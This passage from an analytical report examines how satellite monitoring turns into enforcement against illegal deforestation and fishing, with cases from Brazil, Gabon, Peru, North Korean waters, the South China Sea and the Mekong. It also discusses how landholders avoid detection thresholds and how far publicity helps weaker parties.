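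*Property-level assessment of change in forest clearing patterns* (Pessoa, Gandour and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the study, calls the evidence that landholders adapted "suggestive — albeit not causal". The sample covers only properties in the register, and because registration was voluntary for most of the period, landowners who meant to clear illegally had a reason to stay out. Properties that appear in the register accounted for about half of the clearing in the two states in the early 2000s, but less than a quarter by 2012. Because the clearing data come from PRODES, the study can show landowners keeping clearings below DETER's detection limit of 25 hectares, but not below the PRODES limit of 6.25 hectares.

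The table also shows that clearing on large registered properties fell by more than 90 percent in both states. Even if every remaining patch was an attempt to avoid DETER, evasion let owners keep less than a tenth of their earlier clearing in patches that PRODES records.

The years after 2012 probably provide better evidence that landholders respond to enforcement. Clearings over 100 hectares, which officers gave priority, fell from 44 percent of the cleared area in 2004 to 17 percent in 2012, then rose to 47 percent in 2022, according to *Beyond the reporting of disturbed areas* (Leal Filho et al., 2026). The paper attributes the rise partly to weaker enforcement, and Kuschnig (2023) describes a gradual dismantling of environmental law and of the agencies that enforced it. The return of huge clearings as the threat of punishment receded is hard to explain by poor farmers clearing small plots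 alone. DETER kept running throughout, so the problem lay in the response to its alerts.

### Who knew how to stay off the map

Richards and colleagues suggest that the landowners with the most capital knew best how to avoid detection. PRODES and Global Forest Change differed most in northern Mato Grosso, a center of soy farming, and in northeastern Pará, where cattle processing, soy and palm oil were expanding. Both states required large landowners to enter their properties in an environmental register, and many hired mapping specialists to do it. Because these specialists had to know the official forest classification, they could also tell clients which land PRODES already treated as cleared or had never treated as forest. Smallholders seldom had such advice, and needed it less because officers were less likely to visit them.

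This suggestion is inferred from geography, since Richards and colleagues didn't interview landowners or link particular clearings to people who had hired a specialist. Large-scale clearing had also been common in northern Mato Grosso, so a fall in large clearings would affect any comparison between the two datasets most there. But the suggestion agrees with the property data from Mato Grosso, where large farms did most of the small clearing. It also contradicts the usual view of hiding as a tactic of the weak, because the register that the state created to control landowners gave the richer ones a reason to learn exactly what the state could detect.

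### Finer images and radar

INPE has responded by using sharper images from Brazilian and Chinese-Brazilian satellites in DETER, and by using radar to detect clearing under cloud and in small patches. Leal Filho and colleagues, several of whom work at INPE, describe DETER-R, which analyzed Sentinel-1 radar images automatically every day from November 2021 to August 2024. It mapped disturbances as small as 0.4 hectares, about a sixtieth of DETER's original limit, and issued warnings covering about 1.6 million hectares, with an estimated false-positive rate of 0.26 percent. Its successor, DETER-RT, was still in development when they wrote. Until it is running, cloud from December to March will presumably continue to hide clearings from the optical system.

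Automation has played a smaller part in this than the rest of the field might suggest. In most DETER systems, trained experts still examine the images each day and draw the alerts by hand, and a separate team checks them. Because field operations are expensive, INPE would rather miss some disturbances than send officers where nothing has happened.

Lowering the minimum patch size that triggers an alert also produces many more alerts. Kalamandeen and colleagues found that 96.4 percent of the patches cleared across the Amazon from 2001 to 2014 were under 6.25 hectares, but these made up only about 39 percent of the cleared area. A system that lowered its minimum from 6.25 hectares to almost nothing would therefore report about 28 times as many patches, covering about 64 percent more cleared area. Officers can't visit them all. Brazil has partly avoided the problem by placing embargoes on farms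 remotely.

Many of the extra patches that finer sensors detect would belong to poor people, since subsistence farmers and small-scale miners typically clear less than five hectares at a time. The old detection limits happened to hide them, while larger landowners had to change how they cleared to stay hidden. Finer sensors expose both groups, but a family with one plot has fewer ways to adapt.

### Forests that thin without disappearing

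Logging and fire can remove much of a forest's timber and carbon but leave enough trees standing that PRODES doesn't count the forest as cleared. DETER has reported this damage, called forest degradation, in the Amazon since 2015, separating burn scars from selective logging. In 2024 its degradation alerts covered about 57,600 square kilometers, most of it burned. That was 271 percent more than in 2023 and the largest area since the series began in 2016. In the drought years of 2023 and 2024, degraded area grew by more than clearing fell, so total damage to the forest increased even as the official figure for forest loss fell.

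Not all of this is a new way of avoiding detection. Leal Filho and colleagues found no significant trend between 2016 and 2024, although nine years is a short series for something that varies so much with the weather, and 2024 was exceptionally dry. People set fires to clear land, and in a drought the fires spread into forest that nobody meant to clear. A satellite image of a burn scar doesn't show whether the forest was burned on purpose.

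Some patterns do suggest human causes. The places where forest degraded four or five times in nine years lie mainly in Mato Grosso and Pará, where crops and pasture are expanding. Proving intent would require evidence of who lit the fires or hired the loggers. Degradation leaves less of that evidence than clearing does, because a thinned forest may have no new field beside it whose owner could be questioned. DETER also probably underestimates total degradation, because it is designed to avoid false alarms and so misses subtler damage.

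### The cost of punishing with the measuring tool

Drawing on the Brazilian case, Richards and colleagues warn that when officials punish people on the basis of a measure, people change whatever it records, and it becomes a worse guide to what is happening. Social scientists call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Richards and colleagues expect PRODES to become less accurate as the penalties tied to it grow more severe, so the official figures would overstate enforcement's success most when enforcement is toughest.

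The error affects anything that relies on the same figures, including Brazil's estimates of greenhouse gas emissions from forest loss, which are based on PRODES. For 2009 to 2013, Richards and colleagues calculated that clearing in the Amazon released about 250 million tonnes of carbon using PRODES and more than 500 million using Global Forest Change. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the two sources count as forest loss, so evasion can't explain all of it. But a country that reported only the lower figure would be claiming credit for protecting forest that it had stopped measuring.

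Richards and colleagues propose building better sensors and separating measurement from enforcement. But a government that doesn't use its best map for punishment will let some identifiable offenders go. Richards and colleagues think that enforcement based on PRODES probably deterred large clearings. Brazil could keep much of that deterrence by punishing on the basis of DETER alerts, and it could check the results against a random sample of high-resolution images that officials never use in prosecutions. Landholders would gain nothing by evading the sample, so it would show whether they were evading the alerts.

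Brazil's experience shows why a second source matters. Researchers could see landholders moving below DETER's size limit only because PRODES recorded smaller clearings, and they could ask whether landholders had also moved below the PRODES limit only because Global Forest Change recorded even smaller ones. Leal Filho and colleagues also warn against using DETER alerts to estimate yearly forest loss, since the number of alerts depends on cloud cover and on which satellites are working, as well as on what people cut.

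## What turns a detection into a penalty?

Gabon's arrest of three trawlers in July 2026 illustrates the whole process, from satellite analysis to a settlement with the owner. Much of the work took place before the patrol left port. FiskerForum reports that Global Fishing Watch ran a planning workshop in Libreville, the capital, for 25 people from the fisheries directorate, the national parks agency and the navy, and wrote an intelligence report identifying high-risk areas and vessels of interest.

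On 18 July inspectors, marines and a parks officer on Sea Shepherd's ship Age of Union surprised five trawlers inside the Grand Sud Reserve, where Gabon bans industrial trawling. As inflatable boats approached, one crew cut its net loose and headed for international waters. The patrol caught that ship and, according to Sea Shepherd, recovered the net as evidence. The patrol boarded three trawlers, and none could produce a valid license or ship's papers. The other two ignored orders to stop and got away, according to the official statement quoted in *Pêche illégale au large de Mayumba* (Ivembi, 2026). The authorities seized 20 tonnes of catch.

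The navy escorted the ships 200 kilometers north to Libreville, and on 21 July the fisheries ministry took over. Its officials had to question the captains and crews and write up the offenses before settling the case under the fisheries code. By 22 August the owner had settled with the authorities. FiskerForum gives no amount, so it is hard to say whether the penalty exceeded what the owner gained by fishing there.

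The patrol used satellite data to decide where to go, but inspectors found the strongest evidence on board. An officer can document a missing license, a hold full of fish and a discarded net for any court, without having to argue that a dot on an image was a trawler fishing. Operation Albacore, Gabon's partnership with Sea Shepherd, has seized only 16 vessels in ten years. Seizing three in one patrol suggests that better targeting helps, although luck could also explain it.

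### Rules written for patrol boats

Many laws would make it difficult to bring a case that relied more heavily on satellite data. Researchers led by the University of Plymouth examined the rules of almost 10,000 marine protected areas and about 120 pieces of national legislation. Only 4 percent of the legislation specifically mentions satellites and vessel tracking, according to *Legal barriers are restricting satellite monitoring of the world's oceans, study finds* (Heath, 2026). Sixty-one percent uses wording such as "may" or "should", and a third contains no clear prohibition. Fabio Favoretto, the marine biologist who led the study, says most of the rules date from an era of patrol boats and eyewitnesses.

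A law's wording determines what a ship's track can prove. If the law says that vessels should avoid trawling in a reserve, a track that goes back and forth at towing speed proves only that the crew ignored advice. If the law bans trawling, the same track is evidence of an offense, but the owner can reply that the ship was passing through slowly in bad weather. If the law bans trawlers from moving below a set speed inside stated coordinates, the track is nearly enough to prove the offense.

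The researchers want governments to replace ambiguous language with explicit prohibitions, define restrictions precisely, and state whether electronic monitoring data can support enforcement. But their percentages describe legal texts, so they don't show how many cases have failed because of poor wording. A court may be able to admit satellite images under general rules of evidence even if the fishing law doesn't mention them. The word "may" can also give officials the power to act rather than giving fishers a choice. Missing prohibitions are a more serious problem, because monitoring can't prove a breach of a rule that doesn't exist. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Marine protected areas* (2026), designating a protected area in the European Union does not directly restrict what people do there.

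### How much proof a penalty needs

*Sea of possibilities*, a legal study of the protected area then planned around Ascension Island in the South Atlantic, concludes that satellite data alone are unlikely to be enough for a prosecution because they are hard to interpret. It suggests adding drones or aircraft, which can supply something closer to eyewitness evidence, and putting a public body in charge of the fishery that could pursue offenders under civil law.

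Civil law helps because the standard of proof is lower. In the British tradition, a civil claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. In the earlier invented example where two sensors had to agree, 76 percent of alerts were correct. If a judge treated that as a probability, it would be enough for a civil claim but far too little for a conviction. Real judges would also want to know about the particular ship.

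Some agencies can impose penalties without a trial. Global Fishing Watch's *From Detection to Deterrence* describes a case in Panama, where vessel tracking raised concerns about the Coiba Ridge. The fisheries authority alerted the naval service and the environment ministry, and they began investigations and administrative sanction procedures. On the high seas, beyond any country's fishing zone, punishment depends mainly on the state where the ship is registered. *Use of earth observation tools for the surveillance and enforcement* argues that states must monitor their own vessels in protected areas there and share what they learn, but a state with little interest in punishing its own fleet could neglect both duties.

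Seizing a ship unlawfully can be very expensive. In August 2022 a Nigerian navy vessel with its AIS switched off approached the tanker Heroic Idun off Nigeria, and the captain, fearing pirates, moved away. Equatorial Guinea later seized the tanker. On 27 May 2026 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Equatorial Guinea to pay the Marshall Islands, where the tanker was registered, more than €14 million for the unlawful seizure and the detention of the crew. Smith (2026), in *ITLOS Ruling*, calls this the largest penalty the tribunal has ever imposed. A poor coastal state that seizes a foreign trawler on thin evidence faces a similar risk.

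### Would more satellites help?

Nobody has built the proposed Somali Basin constellation, but its design study gives a sense of what much better sensing would require. Kanjumba and Norman Fitz-Coy, an aerospace engineer at the University of Florida, modeled 24 satellites in orbits tilted 20 degrees from the equator. Most imaging satellites pass near the poles and spend much of each orbit far from the tropics. The tilted orbits would bring a satellite over the basin about every 1.1 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for 24 satellites in polar orbits.

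More frequent passes would help patrols as well as analysts. A ship moving at 10 knots travels about 20 kilometers in 1.1 hours and 63 kilometers in 3.4 hours, so a patrol boat would have a much smaller area to search after the shorter gap. Both times are the longest gaps between images if every pass produced an image of the right place. That assumption is optimistic because each radar satellite could take images for only a few minutes per orbit.

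The system would cost about $347 million over five years, or roughly $25 for each confirmed detection, according to allAfrica. That implies about 14 million detections, or 7,600 a day. Most would probably be repeat sightings of the same boats, and many of those boats would be fishing legally. Even so, no coast guard in the region could investigate more than a tiny fraction of the detections.

Kanjumba compares the cost of the satellites with the $11 billion or more that African economies lose to illegal fishing each year, and concludes that money for sensing isn't the obstacle. The comparison favors that conclusion because the losses are for the whole continent, while the satellites would watch one basin. Kanjumba also concludes that enforcement is harder than monitoring. A satellite can't board a ship or take its owner to court, so neighboring states would have to share the costs and the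 patrols, and their governments would have to be willing to act.

Indonesia's experience in the North Natuna Sea, at the southern end of the South China Sea, supports this view. *From Enforcement to Resilience* reports that illegal fishing there declined while Indonesia was patrolling heavily and seizing vessels, and returned when the patrols eased. The inspection game predicts this pattern when a watcher cuts back after violations fall.

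### Catching offenders in the act

Investigators on land usually have more time to build a case, but some laws remove that advantage. In Peru, police can arrest someone for illegal deforestation only if they catch the person in the act. *Smartphones and Satellite Imagery* (Bewick and Ruiz, 2019) describes how this affected Buen Jardín de Callarú, an Indigenous Ticuna community near the borders with Brazil and Colombia.

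In September 2018 the community's monitors followed a GLAD satellite alert to almost seven hectares of burned forest, newly planted with coca. They took photographs with map coordinates, measured the clearing and recorded the names of suspects. The village then voted unanimously to file a formal complaint, which no Indigenous community in the region had done before.

Six representatives of the environmental prosecutor's office and ten police officers didn't reach the site until December. They found an empty field. The monitors suggested going on to a nearby house, but the prosecutors said legal protocol didn't allow them to investigate further. The monitors went ahead with two police officers and found the suspect's house in the middle of 30 hectares of coca. They could do nothing without the prosecutors, so they turned back.

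The prosecutors later summoned the suspects to a hearing, which began an investigation that could take eight months or more. By March 2019 the monitors had detected no new clearing, and one of them said the growers were leaving the community alone. Three months is a short period to judge by, but the visit may have deterred the growers even though nobody had punished them.

The rule about catching offenders in the act is only one obstacle in Peru. WRI's *Use of Near-Real-Time Deforestation Alerts*, a study of how Peruvian agencies and civil society groups use the alerts, finds that cloud cover and other technical limits cause fewer problems than governance does. Agencies lack money for field visits, some officials are corrupt, and it is often unclear which agency is responsible.

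### Punishing from a distance

Brazil imposes penalties that don't require anyone to reach the forest in time. On 6 May 2025 the government barred 545 rural properties in the state of Pará from selling crops and livestock, at home or abroad, according to Mongabay's *Brazil antideforestation operation blacklists more than 500 farms in the Amazon* (2025). Ibama, which had previously imposed such embargoes one property at a time, used satellite alerts to issue hundreds at once. The order named 615 ranchers and farmers and gave them until 6 June to remove all their livestock, after which Ibama could impose fines and other penalties.

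Unlike the older system, an embargo doesn't require officers to arrive while the tractor is still there or the government to collect a fine. It punishes owners by cutting off their access to buyers. In the deterrence condition, this raises the share of detections that lead to punishment. An embargo may also be safer for officers, because most of the properties lie near Castelo dos Sonhos, where several environmental defenders have been murdered.

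Owners can still evade an embargo. The order required them to move their cattle, and someone with a second farm could presumably sell the animals from there. To stop this, buyers would have to know where each animal had grazed, which satellite images can't show.

A remote penalty also removes a check on mistakes, because no officer has to visit the farm first. The alerts may cause few of these mistakes. At DETER-R's false-positive rate of 0.26 percent, only one or two of the 545 embargoes would rest on a misread image. But officials can match a real clearing to the wrong owner, rely on an outdated boundary, or overlook a permit. If they made such errors in 5 percent of cases, about 27 farms would be wrongly embargoed.

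Farmers can appeal, but the penalty takes effect first. Residents told Mongabay that the embargo had caused fear among farmers and that they planned to contest it. Farmers on the list were likely to miss the June deadline for farm credit, so someone who won an appeal in September could still have lost a season's loan. The government could let farmers keep access to credit while it decides their appeals, but guilty owners would then appeal just to gain time. A better compromise would be to decide simple disputes, such as a wrong name or an existing permit, before the credit deadline. That would require enough staff to handle hundreds of cases in a month.

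### Who owns the ship?

Remote punishment depends on linking a place to a person. Land registers do this imperfectly, and at sea, shell companies and changes of flag make it even harder. If authorities can't find a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls it or profits from it, they can punish a captain or confiscate an old ship while the owner sends another.

On 17 June 2026, at the Our Ocean Conference in Kenya, 15 governments adopted the Mombasa Declaration on fishing transparency. Mongabay's *To help combat illegal fishing, 15 countries commit to sharing fisheries data* (2026) quotes Cephas Asare of the Environmental Justice Foundation, a British campaign group, as saying that offenders evade one country's rules by moving to another. According to Only One's *Charting the Course for Transparent Seas*, signatories promise to modernize their vessel registries, publish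 fishing licenses and access agreements, collect information on beneficial owners, and ensure that every industrial fishing vessel has a permanent identifier, such as an IMO number.

Such records could have helped Gabon, which *Major Fishing Powers Fail to Sign Mombasa Declaration* (Shinn, 2026) lists as a sixteenth signatory. The three trawlers Gabon seized a month later flew the Congolese flag and had crossed its southern sea border with the Republic of the Congo, another signatory. If the two that escaped were also on that country's register, Gabon could ask who owned them and pursue the owner without finding the ships again. Whether it would get an answer depends on how fully Congo keeps a promise it made only weeks earlier.

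The declaration is weaker because China, Japan and Spain, which all have large fishing fleets, haven't signed it, and because an owner who dislikes the new rules can register a ship in a country that hasn't signed. Owners from around the world register ships in Panama, so its participation matters beyond its own fishing industry. Panama already discloses beneficial owners for its international fleet, and it has agreed to publish the tracking data of nearly 200 domestic fishing vessels, according to Global Fishing Watch.

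Knowing who runs a ship doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay its fines. In June 2019 Ghana caught the Lu Rong Yuan Yu 956, a trawler operated by the Chinese company Rongcheng Ocean Fishery, with illegal nets and undersized fish, and fined its owners $1 million. They didn't pay. Ghana caught the ship again in May 2020 for almost identical offenses, then licensed it to fish while the ship awaited another hearing, according to Modern Ghana's *Chinese-owned trawler re-licensed*. The state could have withheld the license until the owners paid. Ghana has signed the Mombasa Declaration, and if it publishes its licenses as promised, local fishers will be able to see when a ship with an unpaid fine receives one.

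## Can a weaker party gain by watching a stronger one?

Few weaker parties can do what Gabon did when it seized three trawlers and made their owner settle. An Amazon village has no navy, and a small state can't arrest a great power's coast guard. Evidence from monitoring may still help them. It may stop the activity, because the people responsible leave or expect trouble if they stay. It may win support from outsiders who have ships, money or votes. It may also lead the stronger party to hand over data or make some other concession. A randomized trial in Peru offers some evidence that monitoring can stop forest clearing. In three disputes between states, there is better evidence that outsiders helped or the stronger party conceded something than that the activity stopped.

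### A randomized trial in Peru

The fall in forest loss among African subscribers to free alerts is hard to interpret because they chose to subscribe. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, avoided this problem by assigning the alerts at random. They worked in Loreto, in the Peruvian Amazon, where loggers, settlers and coca growers cut into land that belongs to Indigenous communities. Leaders of Indigenous federations picked 76 communities out of 122, and the organizers drew lots in front of them to assign 39 to the program and 37 to a comparison group.

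Each community in the program chose three monitors. They learned to use a smartphone mapping app, received monthly alerts from the Peruvian government's Geobosques platform, and earned money for patrolling once a month. The average community had 486 people and about 6,500 hectares of land, so an alert could save the monitors a lot of walking. The community then decided whether to confront the people responsible, call the authorities, or do nothing.

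Three of the 39 communities never took part. One was heavily involved in the timber trade and wasn't interested, and the other two were so close to illegal activity that staff couldn't reach them safely. The researchers kept all three in the program group in the analysis, because dropping the most dangerous places from only one group would have biased the comparison.

### How much forest the program saved

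In the first year, communities in the program lost 8.4 hectares less forest on average than the others, a reduction of 52 percent. In the second year the difference was 3.3 hectares, or 21 percent according to Rainforest Foundation (2021), the non-profit that designed and ran the program. Over both years, the reduction was 37 percent.

These averages are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first year runs from 19.4 hectares less loss to 2.6 hectares more, and for the second year from 13.6 less to 7.0 more. The researchers had decided in advance to test only for a reduction, which makes statistical significance easier to reach, but the first-year result still narrowly missed the usual threshold. World Resources Institute's *Beyond Satellite Monitoring* (2022) states without qualification that the communities cut deforestation by half in one year, which is more than the trial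 supports.

Almost all of the gain came from communities that had been losing forest quickly before the trial. In the half at greater risk, the program reduced first-year loss by an estimated 22 hectares per community, with an interval from 46.3 hectares less loss to 2.3 hectares more. In the other half it made no detectable difference, probably because there was little clearing to prevent. The program seems to have worked mainly by preventing large clearings in the worst-hit tenth of the communities. An organization with a small budget could therefore start with the most threatened communities, but the estimate depends heavily on about eight of them.

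Slough and colleagues also checked whether the clearing had moved to land just outside the communities. They found no sign of this, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. Their satellite data don't record logging that thins a forest without clearing it, so loggers could have switched to that without affecting the results.

The researchers explain the weaker second year by a state campaign against coca growing in the region. The campaign may have reduced clearing in the comparison communities that had lost the most forest, leaving less room for the program to make a difference. But the published percentages imply that the comparison communities lost about 16 hectares each in the first year and nearly as much in the second, so the campaign can't have lowered their average much unless clearing would otherwise have increased. Places with unusually heavy losses in one year also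 tend to lose less in the next, even without a campaign. The difference between the program's effects in the two years is not statistically significant, so the effect may not have faded.

### Alerts or wages?

The trial can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of the pay, because every community in the program received both, along with training and phones. However, the monitors' records show that the number of clearings they reported each month doubled during the first year, while the number of patrols and the distance they covered stayed about the same. The pay didn't depend on the number of reports, so it can't explain the increase. The monitors were getting better at finding clearings, either because the alerts told them where to look or because they were learning where people tended to cut.

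The wages probably explain why the patrols continued. Villages in the region traditionally rely on volunteers, and some people leave the work to others. A year into the program, residents were 22.5 percentage points more likely than those in the comparison communities to name the monitors as the authority responsible for the forest. They were also less willing to contribute to community patrols. Slough and colleagues interpret this as a change from volunteer work to a paid public service, which may be more reliable while the money lasts. If the funding ended, a village might have neither paid monitors nor volunteers.

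In the earlier study of 22 countries, subscriptions to alerts alone had no robust effect in South America. This suggests that the wages and training mattered in Peru, but only a trial that gave some villages alerts without pay and others pay without alerts could settle the question.

The monitors were sometimes watching people no stronger than themselves. Outsiders did most of the clearing, but community leaders told the researchers that individual residents or families had often made private deals with these outsiders. A village assembly can put pressure on a neighbor much more easily than on a logging crew, so some of the program's effect may have come from communities policing their own members.

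### Community monitoring in other countries

The Peruvian trial was one of six that researchers designed together. The others were in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia and Uganda. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) combined the results in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. The average effect was smaller than in Peru but much more certain. If monitoring did nothing, a result this strong would occur less than one time in 200. EGAP's summary of the same title reports that monitoring reduced the use of shared resources, improved knowledge of how to manage them, and made users more satisfied.

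The combined result supports community monitoring in general. It provides little evidence about satellites, because several of the trials concerned water, where forest alerts are no use. It also provides little evidence about whether weaker parties gain by watching stronger ones, since people who monitor a village water supply are mostly watching their neighbors.

*Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* describes a trial in Ceará state in which few of the 80 communities selected for a groundwater monitoring program took it up, despite careful preparation. Uptake was lower where leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. The trial in Costa Rica was more encouraging, but *Community-based monitoring to facilitate water management by local institutions in Costa Rica* says the trial needs replication.

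### Squid boats in North Korean waters

In 2017 the UN Security Council barred North Korea from selling fishing rights to foreigners. Chinese boats kept fishing there, and most didn't broadcast their positions. *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found them by combining AIS position broadcasts with radar, daytime photographs and night images, which show the bright lamps that squid boats use to attract their catch. The study counted more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018. Over the two years the boats caught an estimated 164,000 tonnes of squid worth more than $440 million, about as much as Japan and South Korea caught together.

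The study made the illegal fishing harder for governments to deny. Unnamed countries had already told the UN panel that reviews sanctions about roughly 200 Chinese vessels, but with little supporting evidence. China replied that it had banned fishing in North Korean waters and that some allegations needed "more evidence", according to Global Fishing Watch's *New Technology Unveils Massive Illegal Fishing by Dark Fleets in North Korea* (2020). After the study appeared in July 2020, China still maintained that it enforced the sanctions, but it also agreed with South Korea to increase joint efforts against the fishing.

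The fleet then shrank, but the size of the decline depends on the measure. Global Fishing Watch's *A 2020 Analysis* counted about 700 different vessels over the 2020 season, down from at least 790 in 2019, but about 50 percent fewer vessels than in previous years during the peak months of September to November. SeafoodSource's *Chinese presence in North Korean waters is down, UN panel suggests* reports that a draft by the UN panel counted 428 foreign vessels from April to June 2021, down from more than 1,500 in the same months of earlier years. The panel evidently counted differently from the satellite researchers, so only the trend is comparable.

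Publicity could explain the drop, because the sharpest fall came within months of the study. But the timing also fits the pandemic, and NK News' *Chinese ships in North Korea drop by 30%* attributes the decline to it. North Korea's own small boats provide a rough test. The same study had found about 3,000 of them fishing in Russian waters in 2018, mostly illegally, and in 2020 their fishing days there fell by nearly 95 percent. Media reports attributed this to pandemic rules that kept North Korean crews near shore. But radar still found more than 600 Chinese trawlers in North Korean waters on 28 May 2020, after the country had closed its borders in January, so the border closure alone doesn't explain the later drop.

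Squid numbers were also falling, with reported catches in the region down about 80 percent since 2003. The UN panel didn't determine in its draft whether Chinese enforcement or depleted stocks had reduced the fleet in 2021.

Some of the boats may simply have moved elsewhere. In 2020, Japan saw a marked increase in vessels from the same fleet crossing into neighboring waters. Its fisheries patrols issued 582 warnings in 2021 to Chinese boats around the Yamato Bank, a fishing ground in the Sea of Japan, but only 19 in 2022, according to the Japan Fisheries Agency's *日本海大和堆周辺水域等における外国等漁船への対応状況について* (2023). That suggests a real decline by 2022. But Chinese fishing in North Korean waters didn't end. NK News' *North Korea reels in cash from fishing permits this year* used ship-tracking data to identify at least 94 Chinese-flagged vessels there in a later season, though such data would miss any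 boat that wasn't broadcasting.

The weakest people involved gained the least from the study. Park and colleagues suggested that competition from industrial trawlers was pushing North Korean fishers into distant waters that their boats were not built for. The number of "ghost boats" that washed up in Japan, empty or with bodies aboard, rose and fell with the number of North Korean boats off Russia. These fishers had no way to use the findings, which also exposed their own illegal fishing.

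South Korea's experience on the other side of the peninsula suggests that finding the boats is often not the obstacle to stopping them. On 27 August 2026 its government announced joint measures against illegal Chinese fishing near the Northern Limit Line, the sea border with North Korea. By early October the number of boats there had risen from about 80 to about 190 (Jhoo, 2026, *No. of Chinese boats fishing illegally near NLL more than double*). The start of the autumn season may explain much of the increase. The coast guard could count the boats but had seized only 13 there since January.

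### Philippine publicity in the South China Sea

In February 2023 a Chinese coast guard ship pointed a military-grade laser at a Philippine patrol vessel near Second Thomas Shoal, a reef where the Philippines keeps a small garrison on a grounded warship. The Philippine Coast Guard responded with what it called a transparency initiative, releasing photographs and video of Chinese conduct and taking journalists on its missions. Satellites and AIS ship tracking help outside analysts count the ships, but much of the material comes from ordinary cameras, and AI has played little part.

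The Philippines had tried this on a small scale before. When Benigno Aquino was president, Chinese ships blocked a supply run to the same reef. The Philippines sent a second one a few weeks later with journalists aboard, and it got through. But Fulcrum's *Something Old, Something New* notes that China later built up nearby Mischief Reef into a military base, from which its ships could harass Philippine boats more often and for longer.

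The newer campaign hasn't reduced China's presence. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project of the Washington think tank CSIS, measures patrols in ship-days (one ship present for one day). The total across six sites in the South China Sea rose from 1,652 ship-days in 2023 to 1,939 in 2024, according to AMTI's *China Coast Guard Patrols in 2024*. AMTI's *Eyes on the Prize* (2026) reports that in 2025 patrols became more concentrated at Scarborough and Sabina shoals, both flashpoints with the Philippines. The Scarborough Shoal figures come from AMTI's *Occupational Risk* (2026), and the daily averages are calculated from them.

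| Period | Chinese coast guard ship-days at Scarborough Shoal | Average ships present |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 516 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 1,099 | 3.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 933 | 5.2 |

The counts rely on AIS, so they are minimums, and part of the increase could come from ships broadcasting more consistently. But other evidence points the same way. CSIS's *Proving Ground* (2026) reports that Chinese forces attacked and injured a Filipino sailor at Second Thomas Shoal on 20 July 2026. The two governments had reached a provisional arrangement for supplying the garrison there in July 2024, which was a concession of a kind. But that arrangement followed a violent clash the month before, so it is hard to say how much the publicity contributed to it.

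Observers had doubted the deterrent effect for some time. Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that publicity wasn't changing China's behavior and that the Philippines lacked a broader strategy for upholding its claims. The Diplomat's *China's Pushback Against the Philippines' Maritime Strategy* (2025) argued that Beijing was even speeding up its actions. These assessments don't show what China would have done without the publicity. It might have sent more ships, or fewer if it was partly reacting to the embarrassment.

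Nobody fines or arrests the crews of these ships, so the only penalty that could deter China is damage to its reputation. China has accepted that damage for ten years by ignoring a 2016 international tribunal ruling that rejected its sweeping claims. Its coast guard also has no reason to hide, because a patrol that asserts a territorial claim works better when others see it. Even SCSPI (2026), a Chinese research group that disputes AMTI's interpretation of the patrol data, repeats an official figure of 550,000 coast guard vessel sorties over five years.

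China's maritime militia, fishing boats that support its claims, is a better target for exposure because its role is easier to deny. Most of these boats can't be tracked reliably through AIS ship-tracking signals, so AMTI's *All Together Now* counted them in satellite images. Their numbers reached a record in 2025, so exposing them hasn't driven them away.

The campaign has done better at winning support. BusinessWorld's *Manila's 'transparency initiative' working vs China* reports an analyst's view that the campaign brought backing from other governments, promises of joint patrols and help building up Philippine maritime forces. The analyst published this on the website of SeaLight, which itself publicizes Chinese activity at sea. In July 2026, 14 nations issued a joint statement reaffirming the 2016 ruling. The United States and Japan have their own reasons to oppose China in these waters,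 so they might have helped without the videos. Still, a government can more easily justify sending patrol ships when its voters have seen a water cannon hit a small boat.

Pacific Forum's *Manila's Transparency Initiative* questions whether deterrence is the right test of the initiative. If the aim is to keep Filipinos and their allies committed to a long dispute, more Chinese patrols don't prove it has failed. But support may weaken. The Star's *Bully vs sovereignty* (2026) quotes Hugo Santos, an analyst in the Philippines, as saying that by late 2025 the country's neighbors were tiring of its "projection of itself as a victim".

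The stronger party can also publish its own version of events. *Unveiling the Philippine Coast Guard's Deliberate Tactics in the South China Sea* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CRI, attributes the confrontations to the Philippine Coast Guard's interest in a larger budget. A video can show whether a collision took place, but the two sides still dispute whose waters it happened in.

### Dams on the upper Mekong

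The Mekong rises in China, where it is called the Lancang, and flows through or past Myanmar, Laos, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam. By 2020 China had built 11 large dams on its stretch of the river. Downstream governments received Chinese readings of water levels only in the flood season, so they couldn't tell how much of a drop in the river was due to drought and how much to the dams.

In April 2020 Alan Basist and Claude Williams, of the American company Eyes on Earth, estimated how high the Mekong would have been without China's dams. They used satellite microwave measurements of wetness in the upper basin to predict the river's height at Chiang Saen, a gauge in northern Thailand just downstream of China. They attributed the difference between the predicted and measured heights to the dams. They concluded that in the wet season of 2019, when the lower Mekong fell to record lows, the upper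 basin had above-average water and the dams were holding much of it back.

China rejected the finding. Its foreign ministry said that Yunnan province, where most of the dams stand, had also suffered a drought in 2019. Chinese researchers, including a team from Tsinghua University, argued that the dams relieve droughts by storing water in the wet season and releasing it in the dry season. Both sides could be partly right, because a dam run this way raises the river in March and lowers it in August, and the American estimate concerned the wet season. The Mekong River Commission, which represents four downstream countries, had blamed the drought mainly on a short monsoon and El Niño. A model based on one gauge can't precisely separate the effects of rain and dams. The US government also funded the study, which gave China a reason to call it political.

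In August 2020 China's premier, Li Keqiang, promised to share water data with the downstream countries year-round. In October China signed an agreement with the Mekong River Commission to share river levels and rainfall from two stations. This is the clearest concession in the three disputes. Publicity was probably not the only cause, since the commission had long asked for the data and China was also competing with the United States for influence in the region. The agreement does not cover the dams' operating plans or the amount of water in the reservoirs.

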